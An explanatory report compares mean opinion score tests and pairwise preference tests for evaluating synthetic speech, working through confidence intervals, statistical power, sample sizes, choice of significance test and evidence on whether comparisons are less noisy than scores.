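# Mean opinion scores and pairwise preference tests for generated speech: agreement, statistical power and cost

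## What do the two tests ask listeners to do?

Speech synthesis is the production of artificial speech by computer. A text-to-speech model turns written sentences into speech, and a voice conversion model changes a recording of one speaker to sound like another. Listening tests with people remain the accepted way to find out how good the generated speech sounds, according to *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023). In this report, a system is a speech generator under test, a clip is a recording or generated utterance that a listener hears, and a judgment is one response from one listener.

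Two kinds of listening test are especially common. In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings for each system. In a preference test, or AB test, listeners hear two clips and say which is better. *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs* (Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues, 2024) describes the MOS test as the most widely used. Comparisons are gaining popularity, and *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) says this is because they can lead to significant results with fewer listeners. How far that is true depends on exactly what listeners do in each test.

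### Scoring one clip at a time

The MOS comes from telephone engineering. Engineers wanted to know how a voice sounded after a line or a coding scheme had degraded it, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published a procedure for asking listeners. The version in force is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800, which replaced P.80. *Listening Experiments*, from a US government laboratory called the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, describes how such a telephone test usually runs. Between 20 and 100 people come in for sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, often in a sound-isolated room. They hear short passages of speech and rate each one excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. The analyst then converts these ratings to the numbers 5 to 1.

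Speech synthesis researchers have kept most of this routine. They choose a set of sentences and have every system speak them. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test protocol for synthetic speech in Pashto, specifies 50 sentences that cover the characteristic sounds of the language and 16 native speakers to judge them. Neutral file names hide which system produced which clip. Listeners play each clip and rate it on a labelled five-point scale, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The Pashto listeners are told to rate how natural the speech sounds and to ignore mispronunciations, which another part of the benchmark covers. In a well-run test, each listener hears the clips in a different random order, so that tiredness, or the contrast with a terrible clip just before, does not always help or hurt the same system.

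When all the judgments are in, the researcher adds up the marks for each system and divides by their number. With marks r₁ to rₙ, the formula is

MOS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Suppose that listeners have given 100 marks to system A and 100 to system B, as follows. The figures are invented.

| Mark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (excellent) | 19 | 27 |
| 4 (good) | 38 | 38 |
| 3 (fair) | 30 | 25 |
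| 2 (poor) | 10 | 8 |
| 1 (bad) | 3 | 2 |
| **MOS** | **3.6** | **3.8** |

B scores 0.2 points higher. The two columns overlap almost completely, which is normal for systems of similar quality and causes most of the statistical problems.

Real tests depart from this pattern in many ways. At Google, Camp and colleagues used a nine-point scale that ran from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Each test used about 1,000 clips from a single system, and each clip received one rating. They list the labels for the whole numbers as poor, bad, fair, good and excellent, which reverses the ITU's order for the lowest two, perhaps by mistake. Minixhofer and colleagues recruited listeners through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and showed them six pages of five clips, with one recording of a real person on each page. The ITU has a separate recommendation for such online tests, P.808, *Subjective evaluation of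 speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, because participants listen wherever they are and on their own devices. Readers often cannot tell which variant a researcher used. In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the scale labels, the increments or the instructions to listeners.

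### Comparing two clips

In the basic preference test described in *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017), the listener hears synthesizers A and B speak the same sentence, then answers a question such as which version sounded more natural or which voice they preferred. The experimenter hides the systems' names and randomizes the order, so each system plays first about half the time. In a variant, the ABX test, the listener also hears a reference clip X, most often real speech, and says whether A or B is closer to it.

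The experimenter has to decide what to do about listeners who hear no difference. Under forced choice they must pick a side anyway, and if they guess, their guesses split about evenly and pull the result towards 50%. A "no preference" button shows how often listeners could not decide but leaves fewer judgments that favour either system. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems in ten Indian languages and let listeners answer Model A, Model B, Both Good or Both Bad, which separates ties between good clips from ties between poor ones. Listeners answered questions about particulars such as expressiveness and noise only after locking in their overall answer. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) tested systems that create a voice from a written description. Listeners gave separate preferences for naturalness, for how well the voice followed the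 description and for overall performance, and the paper reports the results as wins, ties and losses.

The usual summary of a preference test is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins against another. If listeners in the invented example hear 100 pairs under forced choice and pick B 58 times, B's win rate is 58%.

A system's win rate depends on how the analyst treats ties, where listeners have no preference. *CALM* (2023), a paper on expressive speech, reports a test on audiobook sentences in which listeners preferred the new system 43.8% of the time and the older one 30.5%, and had no preference in the remaining 25.7%. The new system's win rate is 44% if the analyst counts all comparisons, 59% if they drop the ties, and 57% if they give each system half of them. All three are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper reports could see 44% and think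 the new system lost.

A preference test can also have a graded answer. The 1996 revision of P.800 added an annex on this method, called Comparison Category Rating; in speech synthesis it is usually called comparison MOS, or CMOS. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011) gives the scale, on which the listener rates the second clip against the first as much better (+3), better (+2), slightly better (+1), about the same (0), slightly worse (−1), worse (−2) or much worse (−3). Because the order is random, the analyst flips the sign of the answer wherever the system of interest played first, and then averages. Minixhofer and colleagues had each listener make 18 such comparisons between a synthetic clip and a recording of a person. F5-TTS, one of their 20 systems, averaged −0.34, about a third of a step below the human recordings.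 Names vary here too, and the test that Camp and colleagues call AB uses a seven-point scale of this kind.

Two related tests also appear often in the literature. In MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor), the listener can switch between several versions of the same passage and scores each from 0 to 100. ITU (2015) recommends MUSHRA for audio of intermediate quality. In best-worst scaling, the listener hears a small group of clips and picks only the best and the worst.

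### What a gap of 0.2 and a win rate of 58% mean

Both invented systems have a MOS between fair and good, and the gap between them is a fifth of the step from one label to the next. The averages do not show what produced the gap. Twenty ratings in every hundred might have risen by one point, or ten might have risen by two because B no longer garbles certain names but otherwise sounds the same as A. Readers also cannot meaningfully compare the 3.8 with a 3.7 from another paper. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers, warn that MOS values from separate listening tests are not meaningfully comparable and that a single value in isolation means little.

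A win rate measures how often listeners prefer one system, and not by how much. Suppose the 100 comparisons had used the graded scale. If every listener who preferred B had called it slightly better, and every listener who preferred A had called B slightly worse, the CMOS would be (58 − 42)/100 = 0.16. If the 58 had instead called B much better, the CMOS would be (3 × 58 − 42)/100 = 1.32. The win rate is 58% in both cases. It also carries no information about absolute quality, since two dreadful systems can split 58 to 42 as easily as two excellent ones. And it depends on the opponent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS won 70% of its comparisons in the test by Anand and colleagues, but those were comparisons with six particular rivals, and stronger rivals would have lowered the figure. (With many systems, analysts often fit a Bradley-Terry model, which converts the win rates into one strength per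 system.)

A system's lead in MOS and its win rate in pairwise comparisons tend to rise together, but one can't be converted directly into the other. *CALM* reports both tests on the same pair of systems. On audiobook sentences, the new system led by 0.47 points of MOS and won 59% of the comparisons that were not ties. On emotional speech, it led by 1.01 points and won 82% of them.

### How much of the result is chance

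If a researcher repeated either invented test with other listeners and other sentences, the results would differ slightly. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited judgments would give. For an average of n independent judgments, it equals their standard deviation, a measure of spread, divided by √n. The marks in the table have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so each system's MOS has a standard error of about 1/√100 = 0.1 points. The gap between the two scores combines the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 points. For a win rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.9 percentage points for 58% of 100 comparisons.

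A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. If researchers repeated the same test many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48 for the MOS gap and from 48% to 68% for the win rate. Equal systems would have a gap of 0 and a win rate of 50%. Each interval includes its value for equal systems, so neither test has ruled out that A and B are equally good.

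Significance turns the same idea into a yes-or-no rule. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the systems were equal. A hundred tosses of a fair coin split 58 to 42 or more unevenly about 13% of the time, and a MOS gap of 0.2 or more in either direction would appear in about 16% of tests of equal systems. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is below 5%, though Camp and colleagues set a stricter limit of 1%. At the 5% level, B would have needed 61 wins out of 100, or a MOS gap of about 0.28.

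The p-value is the probability of preferences like the listeners', given that the two systems are the same. It is easy to misread, and a doctoral dissertation, *Automated detection of pronunciation errors in non-native English speech employing deep learning* (2022), describes it as the probability that the systems are the same, given the listeners' preferences. But the dissertation correctly says that the usual calculation for AB tests holds only if the judgments are independent. Each listener has habits, so a hundred judgments from five people carry less information than a hundred from a hundred people, and the simple formulas then underestimate the standard error.

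Researchers also disagree about whether to average the marks at all. The five labels have an order, but the step from bad to poor may not equal the step from good to excellent. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend significance tests that use only the order of the marks, such as the Mann-Whitney U test. Camp and colleagues answer that methods based on averages have proved robust even when the data violate their assumptions, and that confidence intervals, which P.800 recommends, depend on averages.

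A test can wrongly give a significant result when the systems are equal, which at the 5% level happens in about one such test in twenty, or it can miss a difference that exists. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose B's true advantage is 0.2 points in MOS and 58 to 42 in preference. With 100 marks per system, the MOS test would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. The preference test with 100 pairs would do so about 31% of the time. Both would usually miss the improvement, which is why Cooper and colleagues tell reviewers to be cautious about claims that two systems are "equivalent" when the only support is a non-significant result.

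The two tests have nearly equal power in this example only because of the invented figures. If the same improvement had produced a win rate of 65%, the preference test would have been far more powerful, and only experiments can establish which win rate goes with a gap of 0.2. Power determines which test needs fewer judgments to detect a real difference. Winner agreement is the share of system pairs for which the same system does better in both tests, and it can be high even when most of the individual results are too weak to be significant. In the invented example, B does better in both tests, but neither result shows that B is better. Cost depends on whether a researcher pays by the judgment or for listening time. The MOS test took 200 judgments and the preference test 100, so the preference test would be cheaper by the judgment, but listeners heard 200 clips in each, so paying for listening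 time might make no difference.

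## How many judgments does each test need to detect a difference?

With 100 marks per system, or 100 comparisons, either test of the invented systems would detect B's advantage less than a third of the time. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace that convention to behavioural research, where researchers judged a false alarm to be about four times as serious as a miss. Once a researcher has fixed the power and the significance level, the number of judgments needed depends only on the size of the true difference and how much single judgments vary.

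### From a gap to a sample size

At the two-sided 5% level, a measured gap is significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would clear the threshold only half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of single ratings and δ the true gap. With n ratings per system, the standard error of the gap is σ√(2/n). Setting δ equal to 2.80 of these and solving for n gives the usual formula for two averages, which *Statistical primer*, an introduction to power calculations, also sets out:

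n per system = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes about 392 ratings per system, or 784 in all. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,570 ratings per system.

A preference test compares one number, the win rate p, with the fixed value of 50%. Each forced choice counts as 1 if the listener picks B and 0 if the listener picks A, and for closely matched systems such scores have a spread of about 0.5. Putting that spread into the formula for a single average in *Principles of sample size calculation* gives

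n comparisons = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p − 0.5)² ≈ 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

(The second 1.96 is a quarter of 2.80² and matches the first only by coincidence.) Detecting a win rate of 65% takes 87 comparisons, the invented 58% takes 307, 55% takes 785 and 52% takes about 4,900. The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap of 0.2 therefore depends on which win rate corresponds to that gap.

We can start by assuming that a comparison is exactly as noisy as two ratings. The listener silently marks both clips, as in a MOS test, then names the one with the higher mark, or picks one at random if the marks are equal. In the invented MOS test, a randomly chosen mark for system B is higher than one for system A 41.7% of the time, lower 30.4% of the time and equal 27.9% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives B a win rate of 55.7%. The result is nearly the same if listeners' impressions vary smoothly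 along a bell curve instead of in five steps. The difference between two impressions then has a spread of √2, or 1.41 points, and it favours B with probability Φ(0.2/1.41) = 55.6%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If listeners prefer B 55.6% of the time, the preference test needs about 620 comparisons. B would have to win 335 of them for a significant result and would win 345 on average, a margin just large enough for 80% power. The preference test takes about a fifth fewer judgments than the MOS test, but listeners hear 1,240 clips instead of 784, so it is cheaper if they are paid per judgment but not if they are paid per clip.

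### What a one-bit answer costs

The imaginary listener knows how much better one clip is than the other, but a forced choice records only which one they prefer. If listeners instead reported the difference between the scores they silently gave the two clips, 392 comparisons would be enough. They would hear 784 clips in total, as many as in the MOS test.

When the gap between two systems is small, a forced-choice test needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many judgments as a test with graded answers. Let δ be the gap and τ the standard deviation of the comparison. A normal distribution with this standard deviation has a height of 1/(τ√(2π)) at its centre, so a small gap moves the win rate away from 50% by about δ/(τ√(2π)). Substituting this for p − 0.5 in the forced-choice formula gives (π/2) × 7.85 × τ²/δ² judgments, compared with 7.85 × τ²/δ² for graded answers.

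A "no preference" button recovers much of the loss, in theory. If listeners press it exactly when their two silent marks are equal, B wins 57.9% of the remaining comparisons, and the researcher needs about 318 of those, or about 440 including ties. Real listeners may press the button more or less often than that.

The preference test needs fewer comparisons if hearing two clips together makes listeners more consistent. The noise per clip of a comparison can be defined as τ/√2, which equals the rating spread σ when a comparison is as noisy as two ratings. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this noise, so the factor of π/2 disappears, and both tests need the same number of clips, when the noise per clip falls to √(2/π), or about 0.8, of the rating noise. For a gap of 0.2, this gives a win rate of 57.1%. Below that noise level, the preference test needs fewer clips as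 well as fewer judgments. If comparing makes listeners less consistent, and the noise per clip exceeds about 1.13 times the rating noise, the preference test needs more clips and more judgments than the rating test.

| Test of a 0.2-point gap at 80% power | Judgments | Clips heard |
|---|---|---|
| MOS, rating spread 1.0 | 784 | 784 |
| Forced choice, as noisy as two ratings (win rate 55.6%) | 620 | 1,240 |
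| The same with a "no preference" button | 440 | 880 |
| Graded comparison, as noisy as two ratings | 392 | 784 |
| Forced choice, noise per clip 0.8 of rating noise (win rate 57.1%) | 392 | 784 |
| Forced choice, win rate 58% | 307 | 614 |

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the win rate, and halves when the win rate rises from 55.6% to 58%.

The rating spread matters as much, because the number of ratings a MOS test needs grows with the square of the spread. The simple standard errors in the replication study by Camp and colleagues imply a spread of only about 0.66 points in Google's tests. At that spread, 171 ratings per system would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2 points. All these counts assume independent judgments, so a researcher who collects many judgments from each listener needs more.

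A MOS test can also benefit from pairing, where the same listener rates the same sentence from both systems. Some of the variation is then common to both ratings and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between the two ratings is 0.3, the test needs about 275 ratings per system instead of 392. A preference test is already paired, because one listener always judges two clips of the same sentence, so a fair comparison of the methods would use a paired MOS test.

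Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They also advise treating published differences as upper bounds, because significant results are more likely to be published and small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the difference.

### Choosing a significance test

The right test depends on whether the judgments come in pairs and on whether the analyst is willing to average them.

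| Data | Test based on averages | Test that avoids averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired ratings of A and B | Two-sample t-test | Mann-Whitney U test |
| Ratings paired by listener or sentence | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Forced choices | z-test for large samples | Binomial test |
| Graded comparisons | One-sample t-test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |

A t-test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the ratings together and compares the two systems' ranks. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences within pairs by size and adds up the ranks favoring each system. The binomial test applies the earlier coin-tossing calculation to the listeners' choices. Cooper and colleagues accept the Mann-Whitney and Wilcoxon tests for MOS data, and recommend a binomial, z- or t-test for comparisons. Camp and colleagues used a paired t-test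 for MOS and a one-sample t-test for their graded comparisons.

Pairing increases power only if enough of the ratings come in pairs. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023), an evaluation of computer-generated gestures, replaced the paired Wilcoxon test used in earlier years with the unpaired Mann-Whitney test. Mann-Whitney had more power in that case because it could use every rating, while Wilcoxon could use only those from screens that showed both systems.

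*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) points out that the Mann-Whitney test compares whole distributions, so it doesn't estimate the gap between two averages and is not in general a test of medians. Speech papers seldom mention this. The test is based on the win rate B would have if every mark for B were compared with every mark for A, with ties split evenly. For the invented marks, that is the 55.7% calculated above. When a paper reports a MOS gap with a Mann-Whitney p-value, the p-value therefore applies to this win rate rather than to the gap.

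Researchers have disagreed about averaging ratings for decades. For speech synthesis, Rosenberg and Ramabhadran (2017), in *Bias and Statistical Significance in Evaluating Speech Synthesis with Mean Opinion Scores*, argued for tests that don't rely on averages. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, make a stronger case against treating labels as numbers. They show that it can produce false alarms and missed effects, and can even put two averages in the wrong order. This can happen when one group's opinions are more spread out than the other's and the ends of the scale cut them off. They recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each person has an impression on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide these impressions into labels. The analyst estimates the thresholds from the data.

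In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) compared the statistical power of ordered-probit models with that of models that treat rating labels as numbers. They fitted ordered-probit models to ratings of computer-generated text, then used them to simulate experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They analysed each simulated experiment with both types of model. The ordered-probit model detected the true difference more often in every condition, and with 50 texts it had about as much power as the other model had with 100.

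Halving the sample would be a very large gain, but the simulation favoured the ordered-probit model by generating the data from it. The model's assumptions therefore held exactly, as they never do with real listeners. Brunnström and Barkowsky (2018), in *Statistical quality of experience analysis*, compared the t-test with Mann-Whitney on video quality ratings. The two tests led to almost the same conclusions when they corrected for few comparisons, but when they corrected for many, the t-test gave a clearly larger number of significant results. They took this as a reason to check the t-test's assumptions, since the extra results might not be real.

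For two systems and a few hundred ratings, the choice between the t-test and Mann-Whitney makes little difference to the sample size. With the invented marks, the t-test would need about 390 ratings per system and Mann-Whitney about 370. A modest error in the assumed spread would change either number by more than the difference between them. Liddell and Kruschke's objection is more serious when the marks cluster at "excellent", because an average can then hide real differences.

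A forced choice has only two outcomes, so preference data can be analysed with a binomial test. Yasuda and Toda make this one of their main arguments for preference tests in *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024). They write that the binomial test and the matching Clopper-Pearson confidence interval are valid for any number of comparisons, whereas opinion scores are not normally distributed and typical samples are too small for their averages to be. This is an advantage in small tests, but Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues adapted the Clopper-Pearson interval to ratings in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values* (2018). In their simulations, it and other intervals of the same family worked well in small samples, where the usual intervals sometimes extended past the ends of the scale.

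A nonsignificant binomial test does not prove equality either. The listening protocol in *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on text-to-speech, originally counted a change as inaudible if the p-value was at least 5% and the upper end of the confidence interval for correct answers was no higher than 60%. The paper now rejects that rule as insufficient and proposes that researchers fix in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check that the upper end of the interval is below it, accounting for repeated judgments from the same listener.

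### Does a reliable MOS take thousands of ratings?

In *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech* (2023), Yasuda and Toda calculated that MOS tests can need far more than 392 ratings per system. A 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 points took 1,000 ratings, and one of ±0.03 took 11,094. They called the larger figure prohibitive for crowdsourcing and suggested that the best systems might already differ by less than a MOS test can detect with a practical number of ratings.

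Yasuda and Toda also examined real data from the VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict listeners' scores automatically. Its main training set covers 175 systems with an average of 227 ratings each. The confidence intervals of systems with neighbouring scores overlapped heavily, especially in the middle of the scale, where the scores are closest together and opinions vary most. They concluded that these ratings could not reliably rank systems of similar quality.

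The figures of 1,000 and 11,094 come from artificial scores that were either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.8. On the five-point scale, this is equivalent to listeners giving only 1s and 5s, with an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, the largest possible for that average. Real listeners also use the scores in between. Hoßfeld and colleagues model highly varied ratings with a binomial distribution, which has a quarter of the maximum variance and so half the standard deviation. They note that one web study reached 27% of the maximum variance, among the highest values in the literature they cite. At a MOS of 4.2, the binomial standard deviation is 0.8. The number of ratings needed for a 95% confidence interval is (1.96 × standard deviation / half-width)², so halving the standard deviation divides that number by four. An interval of ±0.1 then needs about 250 ratings, and ±0.03 needs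 about 2,700.

Yasuda and Toda also warn that the ordinary formula, which assumes a bell curve, makes intervals too narrow. Their results suggest that this hardly matters in large tests. For an interval of ±0.1, the ordinary formula gives 983 ratings and the exact calculation gives 1,000. The shortfall is proportionally larger in small tests. For ±0.3, the formula gives 109 ratings and the exact calculation gives 120. A bound that assumes nothing about the distribution gives 2,951 ratings for ±0.1, but it covers the worst case and greatly overstates what an actual test needs.

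Their rule for telling two systems apart is also too strict. They require that the two 95% confidence intervals not overlap, so the gap must be twice the half-width of each interval, or 3.92 standard errors of a single MOS. A direct test of the difference requires only 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. Their rule therefore requires a gap 41% larger, or twice as many ratings for the same gap, and for equal systems it gives a false alarm about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on measures of biological diversity, the 95% intervals of two equal populations likewise overlapped 99.5% of the time, and 84% intervals were needed to imitate a 5% test. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals imply no significant difference.

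By Yasuda and Toda's reasoning, distinguishing two systems whose mean scores differ by 0.2 points would take confidence intervals of ±0.1 and 1,000 ratings per system. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, directly testing the difference between the means needs about 250 ratings per system for 80% power.

Their conclusion about the VoiceMOS data still holds after these corrections. They used the measured spread for the real ratings, so only the objection about overlap applies to that analysis. With 227 ratings per system and a spread of 1 point, neighbouring systems would need to differ by 0.18 points under a direct test, and by 0.26 under the stricter rule. But 175 systems spaced evenly from 1 to 5 would be only 0.023 points apart. Separating each from the next at 80% power would take about 30,000 ratings per system, which no crowdsourcing budget will cover. Testing whether one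 new system beats one old one is much easier.

Yasuda and Toda recommend replacing scores with comparisons and letting an algorithm choose each new pair based on the results so far. They cite earlier work to claim that comparisons are faster and less noisy, but ran no preference test themselves. They do suggest the right criterion for choosing between the methods, though, which is their relative noise rather than the number of possible pairs. For two systems and a budget counted in clips, the dividing line is the ratio of 0.8.

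### The rule of 30 listeners and 150 judgments

Before such calculations were common in speech synthesis, researchers mostly followed custom in choosing how many listeners to use. In *Are we using enough listeners?* (2015), Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter surveyed the papers at Interspeech 2014, a large speech conference, and found 24 studies with preference tests and 22 with MOS tests. Eighteen of these 46 used ten listeners or fewer.

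Wester and colleagues used the 2013 Blizzard Challenge to estimate how many listeners would have been enough. In this series of evaluations, research groups submit speech synthesizers to a common listening test. The 2013 test had 11 systems, one of them natural speech, and 194 listeners: 50 paid participants in sound-isolated booths, 92 online volunteers and 52 speech experts. Each listener rated nearly every system five times for naturalness. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller groups of listeners at random, counted how many of the 55 pairs of systems differed significantly at each group size, and compared each group's ranking with the ranking from all listeners. Thirty paid participants were enough for a rank correlation above 0.98. Volunteers agreed less well with the full ranking and found fewer significant differences for the same number of listeners, perhaps because poor equipment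 made subtle faults harder to hear. The correlations are somewhat inflated, as the researchers acknowledge, because each small group was also part of the full set.

One recommendation is to use at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments for each MOS, and considerably more for crowdsourced tests. This suited the systems of 2013, which used very different techniques and often differed clearly in quality. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a test with 150 ratings per system has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 points, but only about a 41% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

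Tests that compare many systems need even more ratings, because each added pair raises the chance of a false alarm. Wester and colleagues used a 1% level with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of pairs, here 55. With that correction, detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 1,050 ratings per system. Cooper and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real differences, and they also accept running one overall test of all the systems and comparing pairs afterwards. In video research, Brunnström and Barkowsky concluded that the customary 15 viewers are unlikely to be enough after correcting for many comparisons, and that 24 are safer. Robitza, in *VQEG Research Tool*, turned their method into a public calculator that takes the smallest MOS gap of interest, the desired power and the number of comparisons. For systems that sound nearly alike, Wester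 and colleagues suggested letting listeners hear them side by side.

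## Is a comparison less noisy than a score, and what biases does each carry?

For two systems of similar quality, a forced-choice preference test needs fewer clips than a MOS test only if its noise per clip is less than about 0.8 times the noise in a single rating. Whether real comparisons are that consistent depends on why ratings vary.

### What a comparison cancels

A rating of 3 can mean a mediocre clip, a harsh listener or an awkward sentence. One rating is roughly a sum:

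rating = quality of the system + effect of the sentence + leniency of the listener + everything else

"Everything else" includes lapses of attention, faults that occur only in this clip, and the listener's shifting idea of what deserves a 3. When one listener compares two systems on the same sentence, the effects of the sentence and the listener's leniency cancel out. If these effects account for 30% of the variance of ratings, the noise per clip falls to √0.7, or 0.84, of the rating noise. They would have to account for 36% of the variance to reduce it to 0.8.

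A paired MOS test gets the same benefit. Analysts can also remove leniency after the test. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) proposes estimating each listener's leniency by comparing their ratings with the average ratings for the same clips, then subtracting it. A second version fits a straight line, which also helps with listeners who use only part of the scale or favour its ends.

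If 30% of the variance is shared, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes about 550 ratings in a paired MOS test or about 430 forced choices in a preference test. Each choice involves two clips, so listeners hear about 860 clips. The preference test can need fewer clips than the paired MOS test only if hearing the clips together makes each judgment more precise.

There is good reason to expect a comparison to be less noisy than a score. A listener who hears one clip has to judge it against a remembered idea of good speech, which differs between people and can drift during a session. In a comparison, the listener can judge the clips against each other instead, and may notice that A slurs a word that B pronounces clearly, even if both clips would have earned a 4 on their own.

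### Scores and comparisons on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether comparisons are less noisy than scores. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. In the audio experiment, workers heard single piano notes and either estimated each note's frequency or said which of two notes was higher.

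To make the answers comparable, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from a worker was larger. They counted how many comparisons of each type were wrong, treating a tie as half an error. Advertising taglines and the relevance of search results have no correct scores, so for those tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, later revised several of the figures, and the table gives the revised ones.

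| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring | Noise ratio (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s | 0.61 |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s | 0.66 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s | 0.80 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 0.85 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s | 0.88 |
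| Search relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s | – |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s | – |

The last column roughly converts the error rates, assuming that noise follows a bell curve and that the true difference is equally large in every pair. If 20% of comparisons are wrong, the true difference is 0.84 standard deviations of the noise, and if 29% are wrong, it is 0.55. For piano notes, the noise in direct comparisons is therefore about 0.55/0.84, or 0.66, of the noise in comparisons derived from scores.

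Both scores in each derived comparison came from the same worker, so the worker's leniency had already cancelled out. The remaining advantage comes from comparing the items directly, and a preference test needs that advantage to beat a paired MOS test. The ratio is clearly below 0.8 for circles and piano notes and above it for ages and distances. The ratio for spelling is very uncertain because both error rates are close to 50%.

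Speech ratings may gain less than piano notes did. Few people can name a note's frequency in hertz, though many can hear which of two notes is higher, whereas calling a voice "fair" or "good" takes no special skill. The tasks most like a listening test are the two that asked for opinions, and they gave weaker support. Comparing reduced disagreement by four percentage points for search results and increased it by two for taglines. (In the 2014 figures, comparing had a slight advantage for taglines too.)

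In all seven experiments, workers' median time to complete the whole task was shorter for the comparison version. The two versions may have required different numbers of answers, so these times do not show how long one comparison takes relative to one score.

Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers, repeating this 100 times, and compared the resulting rankings with the true order. For piano notes, the rank correlation was 0.51 from comparisons and 0.30 from scores. For distances, it was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from scores. The 0.09 is hard to reconcile with the revised table, where single workers' scores put only 20% of distance pairs in the wrong order. Pooling five such workers should not produce a nearly random ranking. The 2014 version gave that error rate as 46%, and the pooled results did not change when the revision lowered it to 20%.

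### The condition on the noise

The 2015 paper also asks mathematically when comparing is better. Suppose that researchers spread n judgments evenly over d items, or over all pairs of items. A score equals the item's true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison shows which item is better after noise with standard deviation σ has been added to the true difference. Take the best possible method of estimating the qualities, and look at its average squared error per item in the worst case. For scores, this error is

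σ_c² × d/n

and for comparisons it lies between

L × σ² × d/n and U × σ² × d/n

where L and U depend on the noise and on how widely the items differ in quality. Comparing is therefore better if U × σ² is less than σ_c², and scoring is better if L × σ² is more than σ_c². Since d/n appears in every expression, the condition is the same for five systems as for fifty, provided that there are enough judgments.

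Between the two conditions, the proof does not say which method is better, and that region is enormous. With the constants in the 2014 version, the proof favours comparing only when σ is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and scoring only when σ is more than about 70 times σ_c. For two closely matched systems, the sample-size formulas give a much sharper answer. With equal numbers of judgments, comparing is better if σ is below 1.6 σ_c, and with equal numbers of clips, if it is below 1.13 σ_c. (That is the same boundary as 0.8, because σ here is the noise of a whole comparison, which is √2 times the noise per clip.)

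Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work. In their 2014 paper, they advise trying both methods on a small sample and estimating the noise in each. A speech researcher could do this with pairs in which one clip is a deliberately degraded copy of the other, so the correct answer is known.

### Can badly calibrated scores beat rankings?

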